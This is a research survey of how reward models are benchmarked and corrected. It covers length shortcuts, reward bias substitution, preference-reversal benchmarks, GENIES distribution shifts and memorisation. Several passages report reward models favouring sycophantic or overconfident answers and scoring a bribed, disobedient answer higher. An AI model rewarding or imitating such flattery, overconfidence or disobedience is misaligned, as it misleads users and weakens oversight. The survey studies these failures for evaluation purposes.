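The other splits have similar weaknesses. The code for the format split prompts GPT-4o-mini to begin the list items with "First", "Second" and so on, so a search for those words would solve many of the pairs. In the image splits, a model could pick the plain caption over the padded or flattering one without using the image, even though the images and captions come from SugarCrepe, a dataset designed to fix benchmarks that models could solve by such tricks. Running the test with blank images would show how much the images matter.

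### Separating length from correctness

A repaired split would vary length and correctness independently. For each post, one language model could write a short and a long accurate summary, and a short and a long summary with the same factual error. Using the same model for all four removes the authorship cue. Half of the test pairs would compare the short accurate summary with the long inaccurate one, and the other half would compare the long accurate summary with the short inaccurate one.

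| Rule | Accurate summary is shorter | Accurate summary is longer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the shorter | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Pick the longer | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Pick the accurate one | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The two halves need separate scores. Suppose a steered model scores 78% when the accurate summary is shorter. If it scores 22% when the accurate summary is longer, its average is 50%, and it has learned only to prefer brevity. If it instead scores 75% when the accurate summary is longer, it is mostly choosing by accuracy. With 460 pairs in each half, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 3 points, so 920 pairs are more than enough to distinguish these cases.

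The labelled examples matter as much as the test pairs. If the accurate summary is the shorter one in all 80 examples, a model could reasonably learn to pick the shorter summary. If it is shorter in 40 and longer in 40, that rule fits only half of the labels. Running the test with each set would show which rule a model uses when the examples fit both, and whether the balanced set corrects it. A run without examples would serve as the baseline. GPT-4o should do all the runs too, with the same examples in its prompt.

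### Correcting one bias at a time

Even with these repairs, each split would cover only one bias, and biases in reward models tend to occur together. *One Bias After Another* found that five strong reward models still had problems with length, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and overconfidence, despite earlier work on all three. Its remedy, which is related to steering, uses linear probes (simple classifiers that read a feature such as length from a model's activations) to reduce that feature's influence on the score. The paper reports that this works for length, expressions of uncertainty and the order of answers, but not for sycophancy or a preference for the style of particular language models.

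A successful correction can have side effects. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment in which researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B on the scores of a Skywork reward model, minus a penalty for length:

reward = reward model's score − λ × number of tokens / 100

A token is a word or part of a word. With λ = 8, shortening a response by 34 tokens is worth 2.7 points. The researchers ran the training four times each with λ = 0, 4 and 8.

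As the penalty increased, the average response shortened from 204 tokens to 170. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with free-form answers, fell from 56% to 41%, while the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. The chance that it was more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one fell from 0.72 to 0.65, where 0.5 would be no better than guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change.

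Training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy where they started, so the penalty caused the rise in confidence and the fall in accuracy. The researchers think training pressure moved from length to confidence, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models give confident wording higher scores. They call this reward bias substitution. This is plausible, but the 0.04 rise in confidence is small compared with the 15-point fall in accuracy. Shorter answers may also give the model less text in which to work out a fact before stating it.

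A test on fixed pairs would miss such a problem. In the standard theory of this kind of training, the trained chatbot produces response y with a probability proportional to

π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

where π_ref(y) is the probability under the original chatbot, r(y) is the reward and β controls how far training can move the chatbot. Take β = 1 and a question with only two possible responses, a long correct one that scores 2 and a short, overconfident wrong one that scores 1. A length penalty lowers the first score to 0.5. If the original chatbot gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, training without the penalty reduces this to 4%, and training with it increases it to 15%. If the original chatbot gives the wrong answer 0.1% of the time, the trained one gives it less than 0.2% of the time either way. The same correction is harmful for the first chatbot and harmless for the second, and a test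 of the reward model alone can't distinguish the two cases.

The paper proves a stronger version of this point. It constructs four original chatbots that share a reward model, a correction and a test set. After training, the correction works for the first chatbot, works for the second but also affects another bias, replaces one bias with another in the third, and overcorrects the fourth. Every score computed on the test set is the same in all four cases, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response. The proof does not show that such cases are common.

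There is some evidence that they occur in practice. The researchers re-tested a published correction that estimates how scores rise with length and subtracts the trend. Across five reward models, the average size of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037, which looks like a success. But that figure pools answers to different questions. Among answers to the same question, the four strongest reward models now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them this new correlation was larger than the old one had been. The linear probes from *One Bias After Another* held up better, with improved results for four of the five reward models when the model picked the best of several responses. (The two papers share three authors, so this was partly a test of their own work.)

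None of the 30 published corrections the researchers surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out substitution. They recommend using the corrected reward model to select responses from, or to train, at least two different chatbots, then measuring length, confidence and sycophancy along with correctness. This check covers only the biases on the list.

The July 2025 results for steering include no test of this kind. A good first step would be to steer a model with the length examples and test it on the other PreferenceHack splits and on RewardBench. It would also be worth testing for sycophancy, which may be linked to length. *Reward Bias Substitution* also analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after allowing for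 differences between models and prompts. A reward model that has learned to prefer shorter answers could therefore favour sycophantic ones, although sycophancy did not measurably increase in the length-penalty experiment.

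## Benchmarks in which the right answer changes with the preference

A model could score close to 100% on PreferenceHack's length split by always choosing the shorter summary. A benchmark can prevent fixed rules like this from working by using every pair of responses twice, with two criteria that have opposite correct answers. For example, the first response might be better under "cites its sources" and the second under "takes ten seconds to read aloud".

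### Why ignoring the criterion scores exactly 50%

Call the responses A and B, and suppose that A is right under the first criterion and B under the second.

1. A model that ignores the criterion chooses the same response both times.
2. That response is right under one criterion and wrong under the other, so the model answers exactly one of the two questions correctly.

The same is true of every pair, so the model's accuracy over the whole benchmark is exactly 50%, leaving ties aside. This holds for any fixed taste, whether for long answers, flattering ones or accurate ones. Random guessing also scores 50% on average, but its score varies by chance, with a standard error of 1.1 points for 1,000 pairs each used twice.

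A score above 50% still needs some interpretation. Let f be the share of pairs on which the model is right under both criteria, and g the share on which it is wrong under both. On the remaining pairs it is right once, so

accuracy = f + (1 − f − g)/2 = 1/2 + (f − g)/2

A model that follows the criterion on half of the pairs and ignores it on the other half scores 75%. Reporting f, the share of pairs on which the model follows the criterion (50% here), would make the failure much easier to see.

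### Reversing the labelled examples

The proof also works for few-shot tests. The tester shows the model a query pair with a few labelled examples, then shows the same pair with examples that imply the opposite preference. A model that ignores the examples makes the same choice both times, so it scores exactly 50%.

Suppose the query pair and two labelled examples each contain a joking answer followed by a plain one. The joking answers are longer and have more exclamation marks. In set 1, the user prefers the joking answers. Set 2 has the same responses with the labels reversed.

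| Rule | After set 1 | After set 2 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the longer answer | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Pick the plainer answer | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Repeat the examples' label ("first" or "second") | Right | Right | 100% |
| Match the preferred examples' use of exclamation marks | Right | Right | 100% |
| Infer whether the user likes jokes | Right | Right | 100% |

Reversing the preference exposes shortcuts that depend only on the responses, but not shortcuts that use the examples. For instance, a model can copy the label from the examples without reading the responses. If the tester shuffles the order within each pair independently, this shortcut scores 50% on average. To catch the exclamation-mark rule, the tester also needs query pairs in which the plain answer has more exclamation marks.

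Reversing the labels on the examples must also reverse the right answer to the query, and it doesn't always do so. Somebody who rejects two joking answers about tax may still enjoy one about penguins. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check for this. The test changes the labels on the examples but none of the text. The researchers then look for every simulated user in the dataset who fits the new labels, to confirm that the right answer to the query has changed.

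These benchmarks report a flip rate, which is how often the model changes its choice when the preference changes, counted only on queries it first got right. A model that ignores the labels never changes its choice, while one that guesses at random each time changes it on about half of these queries. The flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without the original accuracy.

### A dataset of reasonable reversals

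Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, applied the reversal design to stated criteria. GPT-4 Turbo wrote almost all of their dataset, Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). The researchers started with 42,000 prompts that had no single correct answer. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo chose two specific criteria and wrote one response to suit each. They told it to avoid direct opposites, such as "concise" and "detailed", and to choose criteria that reasonable people might hold.

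GPT-4 Turbo then checked the samples it had generated and rejected any in which either response was poor or either preference was unclear. For each criterion, it also wrote a scenario of up to 100 words that implied the criterion without stating it. After further filtering, 11,167 pairs of responses remained. Pitis and colleagues kept 1,000 of them for testing, with no prompts in common with the training set. They also answered 100 blind questions with stated criteria and 100 with scenarios, and agreed with the labels on 97% and 95% of them, respectively.

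One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first criterion calls for verified nutritional facts and historical data, and the second for the economic impact on the food industry. If small words like "and" are ignored, the first criterion shares four words with the response written for it and two with the other response. The second shares five words with the response written for it and two with the other. A program that picked the response sharing more words with the criterion would therefore be right both times, without understanding either criterion. Pitis and colleagues give no score for such a program over the whole dataset, but they acknowledge that avoiding ambiguous samples made the test rather easy.

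| Model | No context | Stated criterion | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B reward model | 51.0% | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.2% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 51.6% | 92.5% | 81.1% |
| Context-aware reward model | 51.1% | 98.5% | 96.2% |

The context-aware reward model is the Mistral model after further training on RPR. GPT-4 Turbo's scores are probably too low, because it rated each response separately from 1 to 10 and the researchers broke ties at random.

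The untrained Mistral model's 86.7% is perhaps the most surprising figure, because Pitis and colleagues chose the model for its results on general quality, yet it could still use a criterion placed in its prompt. It did much worse on the scenarios than on the stated criteria, as one would expect if it relied partly on matching words. *RewardAnything* (2025), which tests models on written principles with a different benchmark, reports less favourable results. It finds that conventional reward models often struggle with principles outside their training, even models that beat GPT and Gemini on a standard benchmark.

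Without context, a reward model gives each response a fixed score, so it would get exactly 50% if the test used both criteria for every pair. The Mistral model got 51.0% and another reward model got 52.3%, so the researchers probably tested one criterion per pair, chosen at random, as they did in training. That reintroduces a margin of error of about three points. This doesn't undermine the main results, but it means the researchers can't report how often a model is right under both criteria.

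### How much of the 98.5% comes from similar training data?

The context-aware model was trained on about 34,000 samples, and 20,334 of them came from the same GPT-4 Turbo procedure as the test. It could have learned how GPT-4 Turbo writes a response to suit a criterion, which is a narrower skill than following criteria in general.

Multifaceted Bench, which other researchers built, is a useful check. It has several responses to each prompt, written for different system prompts (standing instructions to a chatbot). Pitis and colleagues turned these into 918 preference pairs in which the system prompt determines the right answer. They also trained versions of the Mistral model on different datasets, including some related to Multifaceted Bench and to another benchmark, Preference Bench.

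| Further training | RPR, stated criterion | RPR, scenario | Multifaceted Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Preference Bench's training set | 90.8% | 79.8% | 64.1% |
| Both related sets and general data | 93.1% | 86.1% | 84.7% |
| RPR and general data | 98.5% | 96.2% | 78.7% |
| All of these | 98.3% | 96.2% | 86.3% |

Training without any RPR data achieved about half of the improvement on RPR, 6.4 of 11.8 points for stated criteria and 11.2 of 21.3 for scenarios. The other half seems to depend on data from the same source as the test. Training on RPR raised accuracy on Multifaceted Bench by 10.8 points, compared with 16.8 for the mixture that included Multifaceted Bench's own training set. The model therefore learned something general. But 78.7% is a better estimate than 98.5% of how well it follows unfamiliar instructions, since the model trained on everything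 reached 86.3%, so at least that score is possible.

Results from the smaller Gemma 2B support the same point. After training on RPR, it scored 96.8% on the stated criteria, ahead of the much larger Llama 3 70B Instruct, but the two models scored about the same on Multifaceted Bench, at 68.1% and 68.7%.

Training on Preference Bench's data helped least, and it lowered accuracy on Multifaceted Bench. This is probably because Preference Bench's criteria rarely change the right answer. The original Mistral model scored 89.4% on Preference Bench without the criteria and 91.5% with them. A model can therefore do well in training by judging general quality and ignoring the criterion, which is another form of the memorisation problem.

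*RLBFF* (2025) introduces PrincipleBench, which has a similar weakness. Each of its 487 samples pairs a response that satisfies a written principle with one that doesn't. The principles concern faults such as repetition, missing information and awkward formatting, which almost nobody wants. No principle favours repetition, for example, so a model that prefers generally good responses can score well even if it ignores the principle.

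### Asking for bad answers

Pitis and colleagues also tried two deliberately strange criteria. One was that the response should be nonsense and the rating random. The other was that the response should be a bad example, with higher ratings for poor responses. They added these criteria to Preference Bench and to 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena, where people had chosen between two chatbots' answers.

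Under the random criterion, agreement with people's choices should fall to 50%. For the Mistral reward model, it was still 66.7% on Chatbot Arena and 80.8% on Preference Bench. The context-aware model was much closer to 50%, at 53.5% and 54.2%. Llama 3 70B Instruct fell below chance on Preference Bench, at 28.9%, but the criterion includes a request for nonsense, so favouring the worse answer is a fair way to follow it.

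The inverted criterion gives a second reversal test, because each pair has both an ordinary and an inverted version. In the table, an answer under the inverted criterion is correct if the model chose the response that people rejected.

| Model | Chatbot Arena, no criterion | Chatbot Arena, inverted | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B reward model | 77.6% | 35.2% | 56.4% |
| Context-aware reward model | 77.2% | 48.2% | 62.7% |
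| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 60.7% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 77.8% | 64.8% | 71.3% |

A model that ignored the criterion would average 50%. The context-aware model usually agrees with people only about 77% of the time, so it would average about 77% if it applied its usual judgement in reverse. It actually averages 62.7%, which is less than halfway from 50% to 77%, and scores lower than both general language models, which it beat on RPR.

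The inverted criterion contains no words that favour one response over the other, so matching words doesn't help. The result is consistent with the context-aware model depending on such matches, but also with training on 20,334 requests for good answers having left it unprepared for a request for bad ones. A version of RPR with criteria reworded to avoid the responses' vocabulary would help separate the two explanations.

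Models also struggle with less eccentric criteria. *Omni-Reward* (2025) records which response a model prefers without any criterion, then compares its accuracy on pairs where the written criterion agrees with that preference and pairs where it conflicts. Accuracy was lower on the conflicting pairs, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Some of this gap may exist because the conflicting group contains harder pairs. A reversal benchmark avoids that problem because every pair appears once in each group.

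### Four responses and four requests

RMGAP, the benchmark by Zhou and Li that the "armed robbery" example comes from, extends the reversal to sets of four responses, with a request tailored to each response. The sets cover chat, writing, reasoning and safety.

Suppose a model ranks the four responses W, X, Y, Z in that order whatever the request. When W is the right answer, it wins all three of its comparisons. When X is right it wins two, when Y is right it wins one, and when Z is right it wins none, so pairwise accuracy is six out of 12, or 50%. The right response comes first only when it is W, so best-of-four accuracy is 25%. With K responses, the right answers win K(K − 1)/2 of K(K − 1) comparisons, which is still 50%, and best-of-K accuracy is 1/K.

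To make the responses differ, Zhou and Li described each one on five scales, which were formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each scale has five levels, and any two responses in a set must differ by at least eight levels in total. The legal definition of armed robbery and the version for teenagers differ by 17 levels out of a possible 20. Seven language models wrote the responses. A model then read all four responses in a set and wrote a request for each that describes a realistic need without naming the style. Two paraphrases of each request bring the total to 13,164 prompts.

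Qwen3-235B, a general language model that ranked the responses as a list, had the highest best-of-four accuracy, at 49.27%. A Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters scored 49.16%, and with about 1,100 sets the difference is far too small to matter. Both clearly use the request, since ignoring it would give 25%. We can't tell how much room for improvement remains, because some requests may suit two responses almost equally well and Zhou and Li report no human accuracy, although people inspected a fifth of the sets.

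The paraphrases test whether a model ranks all four responses identically for three versions of the same request. The Skywork model did so 57.95% of the time and Qwen3-235B only 16.34%. Zhou and Li attribute the inconsistency to the difficulty of producing a whole ranking at once. They also shuffled the responses before each ranking, so some of the inconsistency may come from the order of the responses and not from the paraphrase. High consistency isn't enough to show that a model ranks well, because a model that ignored the request entirely would score 100%.

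RM-Mistral-7B's result on RMGAP looks like a technical fault. The model, which Pitis and colleagues started from, scored 50.01% pairwise and 25.15% best-of-four. A model that ignored the request would score about the same, but it would be perfectly consistent. The least consistent reward model in the test, which is very probably RM-Mistral-7B, scored 0.60% on consistency, compared with 0.17% for random rankings. RM-Mistral-7B scored 74.9% on RPR's scenarios, which also describe a need without naming it, so it is unlikely to produce noise on RMGAP unless something went wrong in running it.

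RMGAP also allows a shortcut. The request for a legal definition is a single formal sentence, while the request about the teenagers' workshop is long and conversational, so a rule that picks the response closest to the request in length and tone would get both right. Zhou and Li could test for this shortcut by rewriting every request in the same neutral style.

### Personal preferences without a reversal

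*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is built around individual users but has only one question per user. Its 2,830 questions come from LaMP-QA, where each question has a rubric listing about five things the user wants from the answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response to satisfy the rubric and another to avoid it.

Five people divided the pairs between them and rated the responses from 1 to 5. They sent back responses with problems in 156 pairs in the first round and 26 in the second. The preferred responses averaged 4.84 to 4.93 for meeting the rubric across the three subject areas, and the rejected ones averaged 1.44 to 1.49. Ma and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of response are equal in general quality. This slightly overstates their similarity, because the preferred responses also scored higher in every area for helpfulness (4.89 to 4.97,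 against 4.30 to 4.55), accuracy and relevance.

In their main test, Ma and colleagues gave the models no information about the user. They nevertheless present their main finding, that the best model reaches only 75.94%, as a failure to personalise.

| Judge | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, question only | 65.45% | 70.88% | 66.76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, question only | 72.36% | 75.94% | 75.51% |
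| Classifier using only words like "the" and "of" | 65.0% | 64.5% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with rubric and user history | 97.78% | 99.09% | 98.60% |

It is impossible to adapt to an unknown user, so scores above 50% in the first two rows must come from something the preferred responses have in common. Ma and colleagues attribute these scores to an overlap between personal rubrics and general good sense. For instance, one user's rubric includes communicating with a supervisor, which most people would consider good advice. The differences in general quality probably contribute too, and Gemini 3 Flash may have an advantage because it wrote the responses.

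Style is another possible cue. The classifier in the third row was trained on labelled responses in the same subject area, using only the frequencies of 150 common grammatical words. Its score of 65% is nearly as good as GPT-5.1's on arts questions, although Ma and colleagues take it as evidence that style can't reliably separate the responses. When they paraphrased every response, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 points, so those models probably weren't relying on exact wording. A few-shot learner given labelled examples from this benchmark could still learn the stylistic difference.

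Ma and colleagues could take two users with different rubrics, write a response to the same question for each, and make each user's preferred response the other's rejected one. The baseline would then be 50% for any model without information about the users, and accuracy above that would measure personalisation directly.

Even the near-perfect scores in the last row may partly reflect word overlap. The rubric shares many more words with the preferred responses than with the rejected ones. On a standard measure of overlap, the preferred arts responses scored 0.317 and the rejected ones 0.179. As with the pineapple essay, a judge with the rubric in its prompt could make many of the right choices by looking for the rubric's words.

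### Following a preference and inferring one

A benchmark with a stated criterion tests whether a model can follow a preference. Labelled examples also test whether it can infer one. Pitis and colleagues separate the two mathematically. Let D be the true difference in value between two responses for a particular user. Write m(c) for the difference that the model predicts when given the user's real criterion, and m(g) for its prediction when given a guess at that criterion. Then

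|D − m(g)| ≤ |D − m(c)| + |m(c) − m(g)|

The first term on the right is the error in following the real criterion, and the second is the error from guessing that criterion wrongly. If D = 2, m(c) = 1.5 and m(g) = −0.5, the errors are 0.5 and 2, and the model chooses the wrong response even though it follows the real criterion well when given it. RPR and RMGAP measure only the first error.

The second error can be much larger. In Personalized RewardBench, the user's history consists of up to ten earlier posts. Ma and colleagues found that adding the raw history to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. A separate model that turned the history into a guessed rubric recovered the lost accuracy and often improved on the original score. Among the personalised reward models they trained themselves, the highest accuracy with user history was 70.52%, far below the 98% or so that Gemini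 3 Flash reached with the real rubric. (Past posts are weaker evidence than labelled examples, because they show what a person asked about and not which answers they liked.)

Pitis and colleagues directly tested inference from labelled examples. They wrote profiles for five artificial users, and GPT-4 Turbo labelled the RPR test pairs and some training pairs as each user would. GPT-4 Turbo then had to reconstruct each profile from between two and 32 of the labelled training pairs, and the context-aware reward model used the reconstructed profile to judge the test pairs.

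| Labelled examples | None | 2 | 8 | 32 | Real profile given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five users | 52.8% | 63.7% | 69.6% | 76.2% | 80.3% |
| User 2 | 78.0% | 86.4% | 86.3% | 89.2% | 91.8% |
| User 3 | 31.3% | 55.5% | 66.9% | 76.4% | 81.5% |
| User 5 | 53.0% | 57.1% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 67.2% |

Pitis and colleagues conclude that 16 to 32 expressed preferences are enough to infer a good profile. With a profile inferred from 32 preferences, the reward model improved 85% as much as it did with the real profile. It improved 61% as much with eight and 40% as much with two, though these two results varied by four or five points depending on which preferences were used. With 32 preferences, inference was no longer the main problem, since using the inferred profile instead of the real one lowered the model's agreement with the labels by only 4.1 points, while the model disagreed with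 19.7% of the labels even when it had the real profile.

The artificial users probably make inference look easier than it would be with real people. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the original profiles from sets of 20 preference pairs, using the same instructions it later used to reconstruct them, so every user had a taste that GPT-4 Turbo could describe in a paragraph. These tastes were at least not stereotypes, because the labels on the 20 pairs were random.

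The five users labelled the same example pairs and the same test pairs, so this is almost a reversal test, except that the users often agree. Any two agree on fewer than 80% of the test pairs. If every two agreed on just under 80%, a single ranking for everybody could in principle match about 90% of the labels. User 3's rise from 31.3% to 76.4% strongly suggests that the labels matter, but any profile might move the reward model away from defaults that happen to suit User 3 badly. Judging User 3's pairs with the profile inferred for User 2 would show how much of the improvement is specific to User 3. Scoring only the test pairs on which those two users disagree would restore the exact 50% baseline without new labels.

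## What reward models carry over to data unlike their training data

Without any examples from the new task, Pitis and colleagues' reward model agreed with User 3 on only 31.3% of pairs, so it must already have been applying a rule that conflicts with that user's taste. Testing without examples is a good way to find such rules, because the model has little else to base its judgments on.

### Sixty-nine changes of dataset

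Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran an early and unusually broad set of these tests. They wanted to know how reward models handle requests whose answers people can't reliably check, such as requests for major advances in research. Developers can train a reward model only on answers that people can check, and then have to hope that the training carries over to the others. Nobody can measure that directly, so the researchers built 69 substitutes, called distribution shifts. In each one, a reward model trains on one dataset and then judges pairs of responses from another, choosing the response that follows the instruction better.

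Most of the results come from LLaMA-30B, a language model from early 2023. Some tests used data very different from the training data, and the model was often still accurate. After training on Python problems, for example, it was right on 84% of pairs about US history. Other tests checked for a particular mistake, such as flattering the user or copying human errors of reasoning, and accuracy on these was much lower.

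Some test sets are easy even without any reward training. Clymer and colleagues therefore compared each model with a simple rule, which picks the response that the original language model finds more predictable, word for word. (Researchers say that such text has low perplexity.) Write S for the reward model's accuracy on the new dataset, Z for the predictability rule's accuracy, and T for the accuracy of a model trained on the new dataset itself. The main score is

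differential elicitation = (S − Z) / T

With S = 66%, Z = 55% and T = 92%, for instance, the score is 12%.

The GENIES benchmark consists of 15 of the 69 shifts. Clymer and colleagues chose them partly because ordinary fine-tuning transferred poorly, so the scores are not typical of all 69. Fine-tuning averaged 4%, while matching T on every shift would have given 48%. The best method, mass mean shift, averaged 12%. It is related to the steering method tested on PreferenceHack, and subtracts the model's average activations on bad responses from those on good ones to get a direction, then checks which of two new responses lies further along it.

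Mass mean shift was still close to chance or below it on 6 of the 15 shifts. The published scores imply that these six test sets were requests for wrong answers, common misconceptions, questions about survival and influence, bribes, pairs of high-quality responses (after training on low-quality ones) and Reddit comments. The Reddit result means little, because the labels depend on upvotes and a student who checked 23 of them agreed with only 14. The result for requests for wrong answers is more informative. Accuracy was about 10%, so the model chose the correct answer about 90% of the time when the instruction asked for an incorrect one.

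In a simplified version of the bribe test, the prompt asks for an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and adds that using them would earn $100. The obedient answer is "dog" and the disobedient one is "DOG". After training on general instructions and exam questions, LLaMA-30B often scored the disobedient answer higher. Clymer and colleagues call failures like this egregious, and the pairs are not too hard, since a model trained on such pairs gets about 92% of them right. But LLaMA-30B's published score implies about 50% accuracy, so the bribe didn't make it consistently favour disobedience. Running the same prompts without the money would show whether the bribe caused the errors or the model was bad at following instructions not to do something.

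### Predictable text and internet personas

Clymer and colleagues think the reward models learned to recognise a kind of writer instead of checking whether a response follows the instruction. Language models learn from internet text, whose writers are often helpful and well informed, but they also like money and share common misconceptions. A reward model that favours whatever such a person would write will judge most questions on US history correctly but misjudge many requests for a deliberately false answer.

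The main evidence is that the reward models made similar mistakes to the predictability rule. Across the 69 shifts, the correlation between the models' accuracy and the rule's was 0.7. LLaMA-30B agreed with the rule on 70% of the test pairs, but with the correct labels on only 66%. Test set difficulty doesn't explain this, because models trained on the new datasets were nearly perfect on most of them. The table gives some results for reward models trained on a single subject.

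| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | Predictability rule | Model trained on the test task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12.4% | 13.8% | 100% |
| Python code | Requests for wrong answers | 42.4% | 18.4% | 95.2% |
| Python code | Common misconceptions | 58.8% | 40.7% | 93.9% |
| Pattern puzzles | Trick questions | 13.2% | 36.8% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Repeating a user's mistake | 94.4% | 51.6% | 96.8% |

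Two results count against the idea that predictability was an ordinary shortcut learned in training. The shortcut would often have worked there, since the more predictable response was the right one in 78% of training pairs for the large shifts and 67% for the probing ones. But if the models had learned it, those trained where it worked best should have shared the most mistakes with the predictability rule, and that relationship was weak, with a correlation of 0.2. The researchers also trained models on datasets in which the more predictable response was usually wrong. Models using the shortcut should then have preferred unpredictable text, which would make the correlation between the two accuracies negative, but the correlation disappeared instead.

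Clymer and colleagues suggest that training picks up qualities common in internet text, such as a helpful or agreeable tone, and that these only correlate with predictability. They say their evidence for this is weak. The idea is also hard to refute, because the internet contains so many kinds of writer that one of them would fit almost any mistake the reward model makes. For a stricter test, the researchers could fix the persona in advance by asking the original language model which response a typical internet user would write. They could then check whether its answers predict the reward model's choices better than predictability does.

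The last row of the table is evidence against explaining the results by a single persona acquired from internet text. A reward model trained on pattern puzzles was right on 94.4% of the pairs about repeating a user's mistake, while one trained on general instructions and exam questions was right on only about 42%, a figure inferred from the published scores. Both started from the same language model, so the difference must come from the reward training. However, the puzzle-trained model may have scored well by chance, because the preferred responses in the sycophancy datasets often share the same words.

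Larger models did better on the large shifts but no better on the probing ones, and their mistakes matched those of the predictability rule more often. The models ranged only from 3 to 30 billion parameters and all date from 2023, so current models may well make different mistakes.

### What reward models memorise

Another way to find a model's rule is to see which training pairs it has to memorise. If a model gets a pair right only when that pair was in its training data, then whatever it learned from the other pairs didn't cover this one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measure this with a quantity called counterfactual memorisation:

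memorisation of a pair = average P(right choice) when the pair is in training − average P(right choice) when it is held out

If the averages are 0.95 and 0.90, memorisation is 0.05, and the model would have predicted this choice anyway. If they are 0.90 and 0.20, memorisation is 0.70, and the model's general rule favours the wrong response.

The researchers used PRISM, with about 58,000 preference pairs, and the English-language part of Community Alignment, with about 137,000. They trained a Llama model with 1 billion parameters 25 times on each dataset, including each pair in 20 runs and holding it out of the other five. They held out whole users, so the model could not learn about a held-out user from their other choices. They then fitted a small neural network to find which features of a pair predict how well the reward model does on it. The results are associations, so they don't prove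 that a feature caused memorisation.

The reward models generalised well to pairs in which the person preferred the longer or more complex answer, but tended to memorise the exceptions. In PRISM, the most memorised pairs often had very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word. Similarly, the models generalised to answers that comply with a request and memorised cases where the person preferred a refusal. Verhoeven and colleagues also found that length affected predictions more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. A model can therefore fit many exceptions to "longer is better" during training and still apply that rule to a new user.

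In the opening turns of PRISM's conversations, the responses come from 21 chatbots, and the identity of the chatbot was the strongest predictor of memorisation. The reward models favoured broadly the same chatbots that people did. When somebody preferred an answer from a less popular chatbot, the models did much worse if they had not trained on that pair. Some chatbots write better answers, so favouring them isn't entirely a fault. But a reward model that recognises their style has learned little about answers from new chatbots.

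How researchers recruit raters can matter too. On Community Alignment, the models did much worse on held-out users with at most a secondary education. These users had similar English proficiency to the others and discussed similar topics, but nearly all had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education, so the data can't separate the effects of education and recruitment wave. Whichever explains the drop, randomly held-out users, such as those in Cai and colleagues' experiments, are too easy a test of how a reward model will do on a new group of people.

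PRISM's users scored every response from 1 to 100, and Verhoeven and colleagues call a pair easy if its two scores are far apart. Reward models were much more confident about easy pairs after training on them. On held-out pairs, the size of the score gap made almost no difference to their confidence, except at the extremes. The researchers conclude that the models waste capacity on easy pairs when they should be memorising pairs with close scores.

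This conclusion is less secure than the others. For PRISM, the researchers built the users' score gap into the training loss, which directly encourages the model to treat easy pairs differently. They found the same pattern on Community Alignment, where the loss had no such term, but there they had to estimate the gaps from responses that several users had judged. Pairs with large gaps also may not be easy. Models did not predict held-out pairs with large gaps more accurately, as they should have if a large gap meant that the better answer was obvious. A person can also feel strongly about an answer for reasons that few others share, and a model can't be expected to account for those reasons without data on that person's choices.

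Each pair's held-out figure comes from only five training runs, so it is noisy. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave strongly correlated results.

### Training on a weaker model's labels

People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are. Researchers simulate this with weak-to-strong training, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. In the experiments by Le and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained on half of a dataset with its original labels, then labelled the other half. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on those labels. The table shows pairwise accuracy after training on HelpSteer3. No model in the table was given examples from the other two datasets, which are also about helpfulness.

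| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small teacher | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Large student | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Large student with ANCHOR | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Large model trained on original labels | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |

The student's accuracy fell by 21 points between HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful. It scored 54.4% on 2,332 Anthropic Helpful pairs, only about four standard errors above chance. Always picking the longer response would have scored 59%. Noise in the pairs does not fully explain the low score, since a large model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels scored 72.6%.

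Most of the loss occurs even without the weak teacher. The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels lost 18 points on the same test. Le and colleagues ran 24 such transfers in all, using six datasets and two model families. On average, the students scored 6.4 points below a large model trained on the test dataset's labels. Replacing the teacher's labels with the original ones still left a gap of 5.2 points, so the weak labels accounted for only 1.2.

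ANCHOR, the proposed remedy, discourages training from changing the model's internal representations too much. Its loss is

loss = preference loss + λ × average squared change in the representations

where the representations are the numbers that the model's last layer computes for each token of a response, and the change is relative to a frozen copy from before training. The reasoning is that a language model starts out with features that are useful for many kinds of judgement, and training on one dataset can distort them. On Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR raised the student's accuracy by 6.7 points, to the level of the model trained on original labels.

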